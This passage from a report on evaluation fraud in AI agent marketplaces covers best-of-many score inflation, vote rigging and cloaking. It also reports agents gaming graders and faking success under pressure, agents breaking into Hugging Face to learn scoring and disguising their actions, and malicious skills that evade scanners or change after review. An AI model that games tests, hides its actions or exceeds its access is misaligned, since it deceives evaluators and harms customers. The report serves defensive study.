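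### The best of twenty

Suppose a marketplace tests each agent on 100 tasks, and a builder's agent succeeds on 70% of such tasks. The score varies with the tasks drawn, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or 4.6 points. The builder submits 20 identical copies under different names and publishes the one with the highest score.

A single copy has a 3.4% chance of scoring more than 1.82 standard deviations above its true level, but the chance that at least one of 20 does so is $1 - 0.966^{20}$, or about 50%. On average, the best of 20 scores 1.87 standard deviations too high, so the listing shows about 79% while customers get 70%.

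| Copies submitted | Average excess of the best, in standard deviations | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 75.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 78.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 81.5% |

Testing each copy on 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve the excess. Testing the winner again on new tasks would remove it, because the luck in its first score wouldn't carry over. If the 20 versions differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real.

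### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a site now called Arena that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. The site then fits a rating to each model so that the chance of A beating B is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. The site also ranks agents, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

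In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests. They found that some companies tested several unreleased models at once and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models in the ranking.

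They ran two small experiments on the real site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that the gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation. Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, gave about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

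A rough calculation supports Arena's claim about how much luck affects ratings. For evenly matched models, a rating based on $n$ votes has a standard deviation of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. The last two columns show how far the rating of the highest-rated of several identical variants would exceed its true value.

| Votes per variant | Standard deviation | Best of 20 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
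| 1,000 | 11 points | +21 | +25 |
| 3,000 | 6 points | +12 | +14 |
| 10,000 | 3 points | +6 | +8 |

To gain 50 points with 20 variants, a company would need variants that truly differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, argues that choosing a truly better variant isn't bias, since helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the company releases the model it tested, but Meta didn't. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version separately.

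Arena also pointed out that the identical copies' ratings agreed within their margins of error, about 20 points each way. This is true, but four rivals still ranked between two copies of the same model by chance, and most readers look at the order.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and see the results privately. If a company tested a model before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If a model appears on the site before its general release, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if it finds a difference. Singh and colleagues asked for stricter rules, under which Arena would publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

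New votes fix most of the problem, but how quickly depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose a company picks the best of 20 identical variants after 1,000 votes each, and the winner is rated 21 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, its rating would still be about 7 points too high if Arena kept the old votes, but the excess would disappear if Arena discarded them.

An agent marketplace can use the same remedy, but it has to know which submissions came from the same builder and watch for builders who submit their 20 versions one after another. OpenClaw's rule against near-identical skills would not catch a builder who keeps a single listing and updates it until it gets a lucky score.

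### Rigging the votes

Arena hides the models' names so that voters can't favour one. Huang and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), showed that a simple word-count classifier could usually tell whether a particular model had written an answer, with more than 95% accuracy on well-chosen prompts. Someone who can identify a model can vote for it every time. To avoid affecting the real ranking, the researchers simulated the attack using 1.7 million past votes.

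| Change in rank | Rigged votes needed | Prompts the attacker must submit |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because the site picks the models at random, and the one he wants rarely comes up. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that he can use the other contests too. The site fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also move the target's rank, for example by lowering a rival just above it. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 new votes, using these contests as well raised models by about 10 places, compared with about 4 for voting only when the target appeared. They report that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

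When Huang and colleagues wrote their paper, Arena already used bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and software to detect malicious users. It also discarded votes where an answer revealed the model's name. After working with the researchers, it began adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. Arena said it knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack at

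$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $m$ is the number each account can take, and the last term is the cost of training the classifier, about $440. Without any countermeasures, the $440 is nearly the whole cost. Suppose the site allows 50 prompts per account and an account costs a dollar. Going from 5th to 1st would then take 4,120 accounts and cost about $4,600. Rejecting repeated prompts would apparently help much more, because the researchers estimate that preparing each new prompt costs about $2.20, which would bring the total to over $450,000.

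Min and colleagues' results cast doubt on that last figure, because their classifier also worked on prompts it hadn't seen in training. On one set of 30 new prompts sent to the real site, it identified every answer from two models and 22 of 30 from a third. An attacker with such a classifier could use new prompts without retraining it, so the number and price of accounts would matter more.

The site can also look for accounts whose votes differ from other people's. An attacker can avoid detection by following the public ranking whenever the result doesn't matter to him. Min and colleagues found that making about 20% of votes look normal in this way cut the detector's accuracy to 20% and reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%. Huang and colleagues propose adding small random errors to the published ranking so that the site can detect anyone who copies it. Larger errors would catch more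 attackers but put more models in the wrong order, which would mislead honest readers.

Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results. Their attack still gained at least six places under the strictest setting. A filter like this could hold back an agent that had really improved, since new votes for it would contradict its past results.

Most agent marketplaces show the names of the agents they rank, so an attacker doesn't need a classifier to identify them. A blind comparison would force the attacker to build one and submit many prompts, but only if the marketplace also made accounts expensive.

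### Agents that exploit the grader

A marketplace that replaces votes with automated tests has to protect those tests from tampering. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent bug reports from real software projects and runs each project's tests on the agent's fix. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tests run in an environment the agent's submission can alter, and that the grader accepts whatever results that environment produces. A submission can therefore change the reported results without fixing the bug.

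BenchJack is a program that uses a coding agent to look for flaws that let an agent score well on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It first works out where the grader handles material that the agent controls. Then it checks for eight kinds of flaw, including answers left where the agent can find them, graders that accept the right keywords in place of finished work, and judges that follow instructions written into a submission. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure to check that it works. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and on nine of them it got a near-perfect score without solving a task.

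BenchJack can also help repair a benchmark by searching for exploits, fixing them and searching again. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the four had none left within three rounds. Even then, a better attacker might find exploits that BenchJack missed. Anyone can download BenchJack, so builders can run it on a marketplace's tests if they can get a copy.

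These results show what an agent could do, and several studies have measured how often agents do it without being told to. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks containing deliberate shortcuts. It reports that agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs, often when they had recognised that the result was invalid. Instructions to produce valid work lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. The tasks were artificial and each contained a shortcut, so the rate on a typical benchmark may be lower.

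Looking up the answer is a common shortcut on public benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found agents on SWE-bench using their internet access to read later versions of the software, where the bug they were asked to fix was already fixed. Wang, Li and colleagues mention a coding model that copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the projects' own history. Its makers had claimed a score of 81.4%.

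*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separates exploiting a grader's mechanics from behaving differently because the agent knows it is being tested. An agent could exploit a grader without knowing it is being tested, because it comes across a file that affects its score. Fixing the grader would stop that exploit, but an agent that behaves well only when observed would pass a perfect grader and misbehave later.

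Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the second problem in *DECEPEVAL*. They gave nine models each task in two versions, one neutral and one that added pressure, a reward, a chance to avoid checks, or conflicting goals. One group of tasks tested whether the models would exploit software tests or otherwise fake success at coding. The table shows how often four of the models did so.

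| Model | Neutral version | Version with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.1% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4% | 64.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks like the most honest of the four models in the neutral test, but it falls behind GLM and Terra when there is an inducement. A marketplace that tests agents only with neutral instructions would give a ranking that is wrong for a customer with an urgent deadline. An LLM judge decided what counted as deception, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 97% of 100 sampled tasks.

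*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents had also disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the run records METR examined, so a marketplace can't rely entirely on reading such records.

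### When the builder supplies the answers

An agent might find a shortcut its builder doesn't know about, or the builder might have put one there. The public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has had agents of both kinds. The operators removed one company's agent because its program contained encrypted solutions, and the company apologised. They removed another because its builder had uploaded the tests along with the agent, which the builder called an accident. A third agent sometimes downloaded solutions from the internet into its own notes. The operators kept it on the leaderboard but scored those runs zero.

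The operators now require a full record of every successful run and have an AI judge check it for shortcuts. They plan to publish the judge so that builders can test their agents before submitting. This is fair to honest builders, but it also lets dishonest ones practise evading the judge. Builders can challenge a finding, which matters because the judge can mistake ordinary research for cheating.

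*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, shows how a marketplace could handle such disputes. It counts a run as an attempt to exploit the test only if the agent's commands show that purpose, for instance by editing the program that collects its results. The agent's reasoning can support a finding but isn't required, since some models reveal much more of it than others. AI reviewers read every run, and a person checks each finding. The researchers left eleven borderline cases out of the count and published them with the rest of the audit data.

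### Cloaking

A website can also cheat a reviewer by showing it a different page from the one users see, which is called cloaking. Search engines read web pages with programs called crawlers, which usually identify themselves. A dishonest site can rank well by showing the crawler a page full of relevant text, then send people who click on the search result to a scam.

David Wang, Stefan Savage and Geoffrey Voelker measured cloaking in *Cloak and Dagger* (2011). Their software requested the same search results, once as Google's crawler and once as an ordinary browser arriving from a Google search, and compared the pages. Pages that aren't cloaked also change between visits, because of adverts or updated news, so the software looked for larger differences in content. The researchers repeated the requests over time to see how long the cloaked pages lasted.

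Everyone who downloads a skill from a registry normally gets the same files, so a builder can't easily give the reviewer a different copy. But a skill can instruct an agent to fetch web content, which can change with the visitor or over time. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the security company Manifold found example web addresses in these skills, and in 359,000 files on GitHub, that led to cloaked scams. Manifold saw the redirects on macOS, so a scanner that runs only on Linux servers might have missed them. Many of the skills' builders were probably innocent and had copied a made-up address that someone else later used.

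Some builders hide things on purpose. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills.

### Changes after review

The security firm AIR tested what would happen if a skill's instructions changed after review. In June 2026 it published a harmless-looking skill called brand-landingpage in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advert. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill contained no malicious code but pointed to an outside web address, and that AIR replaced the content at that address after the scanners had cleared the skill. The new instructions collected only the user's email address.

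The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, and that neither its GitHub stars nor its open-source reputation gave any warning. The scanners may have read the files correctly. Even a scanner that made no mistakes about the files would have passed the skill, because the later instructions didn't exist at the time of the scan.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The number is AIR's own, and the company has an interest in it because it sells a firewall that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compares AIR's account with the traces the skill left on GitHub, including the request to add it and the review of that request, and marks which parts rest only on AIR's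 word. The method is simple enough that it doesn't depend on the number.

Criminals do something similar with the skill's own files. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and added code to steal passwords later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though some of those may have been fake.

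### Testing like a customer

A marketplace can adapt the cloaking study's method by using each listing as a customer would, without warning the builder. The retests need ordinary accounts, varied network addresses and operating systems, and requests that look like real work. A listing that misbehaves on a fraction $p$ of ordinary requests has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of misbehaving at least once in $k$ retests. If it misbehaves one time in ten, 29 retests give a 95% chance of seeing it. If it misbehaves one time in a hundred, the same chance takes 299 retests.

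Retesting all 65,175 ClawHub listings 29 times each would take 1.9 million runs, or about $95,000 at an assumed five cents a run. Retesting only the most downloaded 1%, but 299 times each, would take 195,000 runs, or about $10,000. Those listings receive about a fifth of all downloads. However, this would skip less downloaded listings, including any new skill that an attacker is about to advertise.

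Even frequent retests would miss an attack that targets one company or starts on a set date. They would also miss harm that leaves no trace in the answer, such as collecting an email address, unless the marketplace records what the skill sends over the network. Some tasks, such as booking real flights, are impractical to test repeatedly. The marketplace also has to exclude its test accounts from download counts and ratings, because a group of accounts that tries one listing after another looks just like the fraud the marketplace is trying to find.

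### Private tasks that stay private

If a marketplace tests agents on new, unpublished tasks, builders can't store the answers in their programs and agents can't look them up. New tasks also remove the luck from a builder's best-of-20 score, as long as the winner is tested on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

Private test tasks don't stay private for long if the agent runs on its builder's servers, because the builder can log each request. Training on similar material can raise scores a lot. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that the benchmark uses only 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge instead of human voters, so the gain may not apply to its own ranking. An agent marketplace with a fixed set of test tasks would have the same weakness as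 that benchmark.

Good tasks are expensive to write, and nobody outside the marketplace can check private ones. Even public tasks contain many mistakes. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order stayed nearly the same. A builder with a low score on a faulty private test would have no way to prove that the test was faulty. One compromise is to publish each batch of tasks after using it. Outsiders could then find mistakes, but the marketplace would have to keep writing new tasks.

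### Fixing the version and scoring it again

Pinning means recording a fingerprint of a listing's files at review and installing only files that match. It would stop an attacker from quietly adding code to a reviewed skill. But it delays legitimate security fixes until someone has reviewed them, and it would not have stopped AIR, because its skill's files never had to change. A marketplace could forbid skills from following instructions fetched from the web, or include the fetched text in the fingerprint, but either rule would break some legitimate skills that need current information. If an agent runs on its builder's servers, the marketplace has no files to pin.

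Pinning also depends on the software that enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in four major coding agents that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin even when its version was pinned. No marketplace could fix this, so users had to update their agents.

When a listing changes, its old score may no longer apply. In the Terminal-Bench audit, replacing the software around an OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, even though the model stayed the same. A builder who changes the model behind a hosted agent could cause a similar drop, and the marketplace might never find out.

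Scoring every new version means running the tests again, and it gives the builder another chance to be lucky. If an agent with a true success rate of 70% is scored on 100 tasks after each of 20 trivial updates, its best score will be about 79% on average, and the builder can stop updating when it gets that score. The marketplace can prevent this by publishing an average over recent versions or by retesting at times the builder doesn't choose. An average would hide a sudden fall in quality, so the marketplace should at least show the latest score as well. An average would also delay the reward for a real improvement.

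### Scores from real use

A marketplace could score agents on real use instead of tests, for example by recording whether customers kept an agent's work, asked for a refund or did the job again with another agent. Builders couldn't then make their agents behave better only for reviewers, because every customer would be a reviewer. But they could still create fake customers, as the wash traders did, and a new listing would have no record to score. The marketplace would also need to see more of its customers' work than many of them would accept.

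The measure works best where customers quickly notice failure, as when a program doesn't run. Xu and colleagues found that agents given inducements deceived less often in software tasks with automated checks, and more often in medical, legal and financial tasks. In long, multi-stage tasks where the agent had to report its progress honestly, inducements raised the rate of deception by an average of 55.73 percentage points. A customer who receives a plausible legal summary may never ask for a refund. For work like this, a marketplace would have to pay experts to check a sample of finished jobs and give them access to the documents the agent worked from.

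## Detection methods compared

An expert's review of a finished job is good evidence about that job, but a marketplace can afford such reviews for only a small share of its listings. It needs cheaper methods to choose which listings experts review.

The table groups these methods into five families by the evidence they use. CopyCatch, for example, tests behaviour over time, while FRAUDAR and TrustRank are graph methods. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured the scanning costs. The cost of direct tests assumes 29 retests at five cents each, as in the last section, and the other costs are rough judgments.

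| Family | Evidence used | Cost per listing | What evasion costs | Typical errors | Fit to agent marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and fixed rules on content | Words, code and files in the listing | 0.05 to 25 seconds of computing | A rewrite | Miss harm in an unfamiliar form; flag honest listings in an unfamiliar style | Cheap first filter |
| Rules and anomaly tests on behaviour over time | Timing of downloads, stars and votes, and the accounts behind them | Almost nothing, since one run covers every listing | More accounts, or patience | Flag honest fleets of agents; miss a builder promoting one skill | Good for download and star counts |
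| Graph methods | Links between accounts, wallets, devices and listings | Little to compute, more to collect | Separate funding for each account, or links from honest users | Flag strangers who share a funder; can't score unconnected listings | Good for payments and on-chain ratings, poor for new skills |
| Direct tests (retests, test purchases, decoys) | What the listing does in use | About $1.45 | Doing the job properly, or hiding the harm from testers | Miss rare, delayed or targeted harm | Best for popular listings and those that handle money or passwords |
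| LLM reviewers | Files or work records, compared with the stated purpose | $0.0004 to $0.55, and 20 seconds to 4.5 minutes | A rewrite, or another submission | Excuse real threats; flag normal use of passwords; change their verdicts | Sorting listings for human review |

### What ClawHub's scanners miss

The best field audit so far covers three scanners on ClawHub: an LLM, a tool that matches fixed patterns in text and code, and VirusTotal, which runs files through about 70 antivirus engines. Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners' verdicts on the 61,990 listings that all three had scanned by June 2026. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these listings, but all three flagged only 446. The LLM was the only scanner to flag 15,874.

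To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang needed people to judge the same files the scanners had read. They kept only listings whose latest version matched their 20 March archive of ClawHub file for file. This left 276 listings, 122 of them flagged by at least one scanner. From the 276, they sampled 80 flagged and 100 unflagged listings, covering every combination of scanners that had raised a flag.

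Two annotators judged the 180 listings without seeing the scanners' verdicts, settled their differences by discussion, and flagged 69. A flag meant that a listing gave a definite reason for a person to look closer, such as a risk to privacy or money, not that the annotators had found it malicious. The scanners' flags were mostly mild too, as the LLM had called 22,862 listings suspicious and only one malicious.

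The table shows how the scanners did against the annotators, weighted to represent all 276 listings.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
| Fixed patterns | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |

Even the best scanner, the LLM, missed about four in ten of the listings the annotators wanted checked. The annotators flagged 24.16% of the listings that no scanner had flagged. The sample is small, so the LLM's true sensitivity could be between about 53% and 70%. The sample also contains only listings that hadn't changed since March, so it misses harmful content added in later updates.

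A registry could treat a listing as suspect if any of the three scanners flags it. Xiong and Zhang don't report how well that rule would do, but we can estimate it from their figures. About 107 of the 276 listings should have been flagged, and the three scanners together caught about 70 of them, or 65%. That is only four percentage points better than the LLM alone, while the false positive rate rises from 19% to about 31%.

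Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, found a similar lack of overlap between scanners across 67,453 ClawHub skills and see it as a reason to use several. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, which makes one of the scanners, SkillSpector. VirusTotal, which looks for known malware, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry ultimately classified as malicious. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged only 14 of those 206, but 75% of the 25,504 skills that the registry classified as merely suspicious.

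The two studies are compatible, since a scanner can be valuable for catching malware and still add little to a search for everything that needs further review. However, the registry's final verdicts came from a language model that had read the scanners' results, so the verdicts were bound to match those results to some extent.

### Why most flags are wrong

About 39% of the listings in Xiong and Zhang's pool deserved a closer look. Fraudulent or malicious listings are much rarer, and when a scanner is used to detect something rare, most of its flags are wrong.

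If 1% of a registry's 65,000 listings are bad, a scanner that catches 61% of the bad listings and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones would flag about 400 of the 650 bad listings and about 3,200 good ones. About one in nine flags would be right, and about 250 bad listings would go unflagged. The input numbers are assumptions. The 61% comes from a test of the LLM scanner on a broader category than bad listings, and the 5% is far lower than that scanner's real false positive rate.

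The result depends heavily on how many listings are bad.

| Assumed share of bad listings | Bad listings flagged | Good listings flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 63 | 3,245 | 2% |
| 1% | 397 | 3,218 | 11% |
| 5% | 1,983 | 3,088 | 39% |

The first row uses the rate from a study by Yi Liu and colleagues, as described in *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Liu's team collected 98,380 skills, scanned their files, and flagged 4,287 as suspicious. They ran those in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a program can do no damage, and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 27 of the suspicious ones. The true rate could be higher, because the scan may have missed some malicious skills and others may have done nothing harmful in the sandbox.

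A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In the 1% example, a second scanner with the same error rates would cut the false flags from 3,218 to 161, and three in five of the remaining flags would be right. It would also miss 155 of the bad listings that the first scanner had caught. A registry could therefore have people first review the listings that both scanners flag, but clearing everything else would be a mistake.

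### Why skill scanners get it wrong

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, including four that skill marketplaces use, on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. For the scanners that use a language model, they tried Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4, none of which was a leading model by late 2026. The ranges in the table show how much the results depended on the model.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
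|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own | Fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Fixed rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Fixed rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and LLM | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Fixed rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and LLM | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | LLM agent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
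| skill-vetter | LLM agent | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

ClawHub's rules did worse here than the pattern scanner did in the field audit, at least partly because Yang and colleagues counted only "malicious" verdicts, while Xiong and Zhang also counted "suspicious" ones.

Skill-vetter had the best overall score in the study when it used Qwen3.6, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per skill. With GPT-5.4 it cost 51 cents per skill and caught slightly more malicious skills, but flagged five times as many harmless ones. Scanning 65,000 skills would cost about $75 with Qwen3.6 and $33,000 with GPT-5.4.

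Most false alarms came from scanners flagging a sensitive action without checking whether the skill needed it. The most common cause was access to passwords, keys or local settings, which accounted for 36% of the findings that Yang and colleagues examined. One scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls because the skill sent its access key to the service that had issued the key. Other scanners treated poor documentation or insecure code as evidence of an attack.

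The methods missed attacks for different reasons. Fixed rules mostly failed to recognise the harmful part, especially when the attacker had written it as ordinary instructions instead of code. Scanners with a language model usually did recognise it, but then underrated its severity or explained it away. These failures account for 64% to 90% of the misses, depending on the scanner, and they mean an attacker can get past such a scanner without hiding the harmful part if it has an innocent explanation. For example, skill-vetter often let a harmful instruction through because the skill's files contained no program that would carry it out.

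Yang and colleagues then added instructions to skill-vetter to address these mistakes. In one test on new skills using GPT-5.4, its false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 in 150, and it also missed fewer attacks. The average F1 score improved in eight of nine tests.

Some scanners give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next, and rewriting the instructions doesn't fix this. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times with Qwen3.6 on a set of skills collected from public registries. AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64.3% of the skills and SkillSpector on 57.4%, although their overall accuracy varied much less.

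Builders can exploit this instability by resubmitting. If a scanner has a 60% chance of flagging a bad skill and its runs are independent, the skill has a 78% chance of passing at least one of three. Pandey and colleagues use a rule that would prevent this. A new scan can raise a listing's severity automatically, but only a person can lower it. The rule would be hard on honest builders if it applied to every update. With a 5% false positive rate and independent scans, a good skill would have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once over 20 versions.

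### What a sandbox run adds

A registry can avoid some arguments about a skill's wording by running the skill. Pandey and colleagues had an agent use 6,306 of 6,309 skills from the ClawHub and SkillsMP marketplaces in a sandbox, and a separate model judged most of the recorded activity. They didn't screen the skills for suspicious signs first, so the test also covered skills that looked harmless.

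One run shows only part of what a skill can do. Judging by their files, half of the skills could run system commands, but the agent was seen running them with about one in twelve. One family of skills included a setup script that would have permanently changed the agent's configuration, but the agent never ran it because none of the skills' instructions mentioned it. Repeat scans matched the original verdict 84% of the time.

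Testers can learn more by giving the skill something to steal. Liu's team put fake passwords in their sandbox, and *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a scanner that tests skills in decoy environments. A decoy can reveal theft that a customer would probably never notice because the skill also does its job properly.

Pandey and colleagues classed 338 skills (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious. To check for missed threats, reviewers read every file in 140 skills chosen at random from the rest and found none. Up to 2.1% of the unflagged skills, or about 125, could still be threats. The team had not finished reviewing the flagged skills, so they don't report how many flags were correct.

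Pandey and colleagues' result seems to contradict Xiong and Zhang, whose annotators flagged almost a quarter of the listings that every scanner had passed. The results probably differ because Pandey's reviewers looked for malicious intent, while Xiong and Zhang's annotators looked for anything that deserved attention. Pandey and colleagues also scored how much damage a skill could do regardless of intent, and 22% of the skills with a harmless verdict scored high or critical. The same scanner could therefore be good enough for a registry that wants to remove fraud but not for one that wants to warn users about risky tools.

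### Labels that move

A detector's reported accuracy is only as reliable as the labels it is tested against, and the easiest labels to get are the platform's own. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, treated the reviews that Yelp had hidden as fake. Using the words alone, they got 88.8% accuracy when they repeated Ott and colleagues' experiment on commissioned hotel reviews, but only about 68% on Yelp's reviews. Measures of how reviewers behaved raised the Yelp figure to 86%.

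These results are good evidence that a method can do well on commissioned fakes and much worse on the reviews that a real site hides. They are weaker evidence that behaviour reveals fakes, because a classifier that agrees with Yelp's filter 86% of the time may only have learned which signals the filter uses, which is what the researchers set out to find. They also balanced the data so that half the reviews were hidden. At Yelp's actual share of hidden reviews, about 14%, the text classifier's F1 score was only about 0.32.

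*Reviews in Motion* (Amos, Maio and colleagues, 2022) went back to the same businesses eight years later. By 2020, Yelp was recommending 41.3% of the reviews that it had hidden in 2012 and that were still on the site. A detector that matched the 2012 labels perfectly would have called all of those fake. The later labels aren't necessarily right either, since Yelp reclassified some reviews several times. Yelp also hides reviews that it considers unhelpful or that a business solicited, and these can be honest.

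Labels from security researchers have similar problems. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills that Liu's team had confirmed as malicious and agreed on only 95. They judged 34 harmless and left out the rest because the skills were risky or their intent was unclear. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public datasets in *MaliciousSkillBench* and found 34 skills labeled malicious in one dataset and harmless in another.

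Buying fake reviews or downloads produces better labels. Amos and colleagues mention researchers who posed as customers of fake-review sellers. A marketplace could order downloads for a dummy listing and record which accounts delivered them, as Farooqi and colleagues did with their voice-memo app. It would then know for certain that those downloads were fake, but it would have labels only for sellers who took its orders.

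### Tests on familiar spammers

Even with correct labels, a test can overstate a detector's accuracy if the same spammers appear in both the training and test data. Researchers usually split a dataset at random, so a campaign of 100 near-identical listings ends up in both sets, and the detector only has to recognise listings like those it was trained on.

Two public web spam collections illustrate this problem. *A reference collection for web spam* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) introduced WEBSPAM-UK2006, a set of British websites that volunteers had labelled as spam or normal. It was the first public collection to include both the pages and the links between them. In their notes on it, the volunteers advise against using the labels directly to rank or filter search results. About 20% of the labelled sites in this collection were spam, compared with about 5% in a second collection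 that followed in 2007. By the arithmetic above, if a detector had the same error rates on both, a larger share of its flags would be wrong on the second.

Graph classifiers did well on these collections. *Web Spam Detection* describes some that assume sites with many links to each other are probably all spam or all normal. But *The Classification Power of Web Features* (Erdélyi, Benczúr and colleagues, 2014) describes a later European collection whose organisers kept all sites with the same domain or network address on one side of the training/test split. One address in it had 3,544 sites, all part of one spam farm. Some teams tried graph methods on this collection and reported no improvement. The split may not be the only reason, since the collection differed in other ways too, including its languages.

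Wang and colleagues measured the same effect on skills. They trained a simple classifier that counts words on 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills, and scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups.

| How they split the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.932 |
| Similar malicious skills kept on the same side | 0.916 |
| Three whole datasets held back for the test | 0.665 |

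In the hardest test, the classifier caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. Of its 340 false alarms, 293 came from one dataset, which suggests that it was flagging an unfamiliar writing style. Keeping similar attacks together made little difference, so false alarms on honest listings from new sources are the bigger problem, and a marketplace needs to test a detector on those listings as well as on new attacks.

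Two of the three off-the-shelf scanners in the same test avoided false alarms but caught almost nothing. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector caught none, although Wang and colleagues ran both without a language model and gave them only each skill's main file. The third, SkillFortify, caught 25.3% but also flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills.

Yang and colleagues' best scanner had a similar drop in detection. It missed 7% of malicious skills in the main study but, with the same model, about 71% of the 154 in a collection they hadn't used to study its mistakes. Duplicates can also make a dataset look larger than it is. One collection of 703 malicious skills from public registries contained only 193 different ones.

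None of these tests includes an attacker who responds to the detector. *SkillSentry* comes closer by rewriting malicious skills in four ways that keep them harmful but make them harder to recognise. But these rewrites are fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep changing a skill until it evades the detector.

### Combinations that worked

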